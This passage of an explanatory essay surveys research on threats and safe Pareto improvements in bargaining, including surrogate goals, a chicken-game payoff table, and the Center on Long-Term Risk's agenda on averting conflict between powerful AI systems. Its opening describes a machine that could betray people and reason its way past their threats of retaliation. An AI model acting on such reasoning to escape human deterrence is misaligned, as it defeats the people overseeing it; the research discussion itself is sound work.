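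People could also threaten the machine. In one scheme Soares discusses, they promise that if they somehow survive a betrayal, they will run many copies of the machine and make sure the copies get very little of what they want. He expects the machine to ignore this, for the same reason the mayor ignores extortionists. If people's only reason to carry out the threat is that it might work, the machine can foresee that they would have no reason left once it had clearly failed.

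Retaliation is more useful between agents of similar strength. Bob's button would turn Carol's gain of 500 into a loss of 1,500, so it could deter her even though refusing couldn't. But it would also make Bob a threatener by the response test, and Carol may have a policy of ignoring threats. Baumann adds that weapons stockpiled for retaliation may be indistinguishable from preparations for extortion.

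### Making conflict cheaper

If targets can't always recognise threats, and commitments sometimes conflict, it may be worth reducing the damage that follows. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement is, roughly, a change in how people bargain that has this effect no matter how they would otherwise have bargained.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, begins with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and a desert between them where geologists have found oil. Both countries want to annex the desert, but they worry that war would follow if neither gave way. Each leaves the decision to a representative whose judgment it trusts. The countries then look for different instructions to give their representatives that are sure to leave both sides at least as well off,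 without trying to agree on who should get the desert.

Agreeing on a compromise may not be easier. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) points out that we can't say whether two people would be better off with $5 each than with a game of chicken unless we know how they would play it. If each expects to go straight while the other swerves, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves.

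Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how to get around this in a version of chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this unprompted, because swerving is always better. Before playing, the two agree to write "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit to real moves and payments that depend on what they write:

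| | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only Player 1 writes "Dare", for example, Player 2 concedes and Player 1 hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "Dare", they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2.

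Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. Since this doesn't change how a player ranks outcomes or gambles, both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Someone who expected to win the original game can expect to win this one, and nobody does worse in any row. The players don't have to agree about who would have won or who deserved to, but they must assume that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally.

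Such agreements seem widely available if the players have enough ways to commit. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write, a safe improvement exists in almost every game where the total payoff isn't fixed.

### Giving the threatener something else to aim at

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a target of extortion adopts so that threateners will threaten it instead of the target's original goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

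Suppose Bob hands his money to an agent who hates Alice deleting a certain worthless file as much as losing $10,000. Deleting it would cost Alice $490, slightly less than pressing the button. If the agent is equally likely to give in to either threat, Alice will threaten to delete the file. Bob still loses $1,000 if the agent pays, but if the agent refuses, Alice deletes the file and Bob keeps his $10,000.

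This works without Bob having to identify Alice as a threatener, but only against purposeful harm. Alice chose the button because Bob minded losing the money, so she will switch to deleting the file, which his agent minds just as much. Carol won't switch, because she chose the button for the $500 it earns her, and deleting the file would earn her nothing. If Alice has actually made the button profitable in order to pass for a trader, she won't switch either.

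DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for work on these methods. The center wants to prevent disastrous conflict between powerful AI systems. DiGiovanni worries, for example, that two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource when neither can yet see what the other has done. Making the commitments conditional may not help, because a system that would withdraw its demand after a clash gives the other a reason to demand more.

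The agenda also covers "renegotiation", with an example in which A and B are bargaining over the values of a future system. A insists on 50 percent and B insists on 80 percent, and B will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could adopt a program that makes the same demand but, if the talks fail and the other has such a program too, fights without the device. They still disagree about what is fair and still fight, but the outcome is better for both, and neither has lowered its demand.

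### Would anyone agree to it?

An arrangement can be better for everyone without giving each party a reason to join. Both sides may accept the principle but insist on different improvements, which recreates the original dispute on a smaller scale. Bob may also be tempted to tell his agent to refuse more often, since he now loses only a file when it refuses. Alice would then go back to threatening his money.

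In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) found conditions under which each agent would want to take part in a scheme that leaves nobody worse off than if they had given the other side everything it demanded. The mayor would get at least −10 and the crime boss at least 0. They could get exactly these payoffs if the mayor burned the 10 that the boss had demanded and the boss kept quiet, which is far better for the mayor than −100 and slightly better for the boss than −1.

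But a boss who could count on this would lose nothing by making the threat. Before, he would have lost 1 by threatening a mayor known to refuse, which was enough to deter him. If removing that loss leads him to make the threat, the mayor gets −10 instead of 0.

The natural solution is for the mayor to offer the less harmful ending only to a boss who would have made the same threat without that offer. One version of this condition, which DiGiovanni calls "participation independence", requires an agent to demand no more than it would have if the other side hadn't taken part. A stricter version requires it to demand no more than it would have if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. Suppose an agent demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known the other side wouldn't. It meets the first condition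 but not the second. DiGiovanni thinks it is still unclear whether the stricter version is necessary.

To check either condition, the mayor has to know what the boss would have done in a situation that never arose, and the boss has an incentive to misrepresent it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents can verify this precisely. DiGiovanni hopes that surrogate goals might make the assumption unnecessary. If an AI had full control of the bargaining, the other side might need to verify only that the AI's goals had changed.
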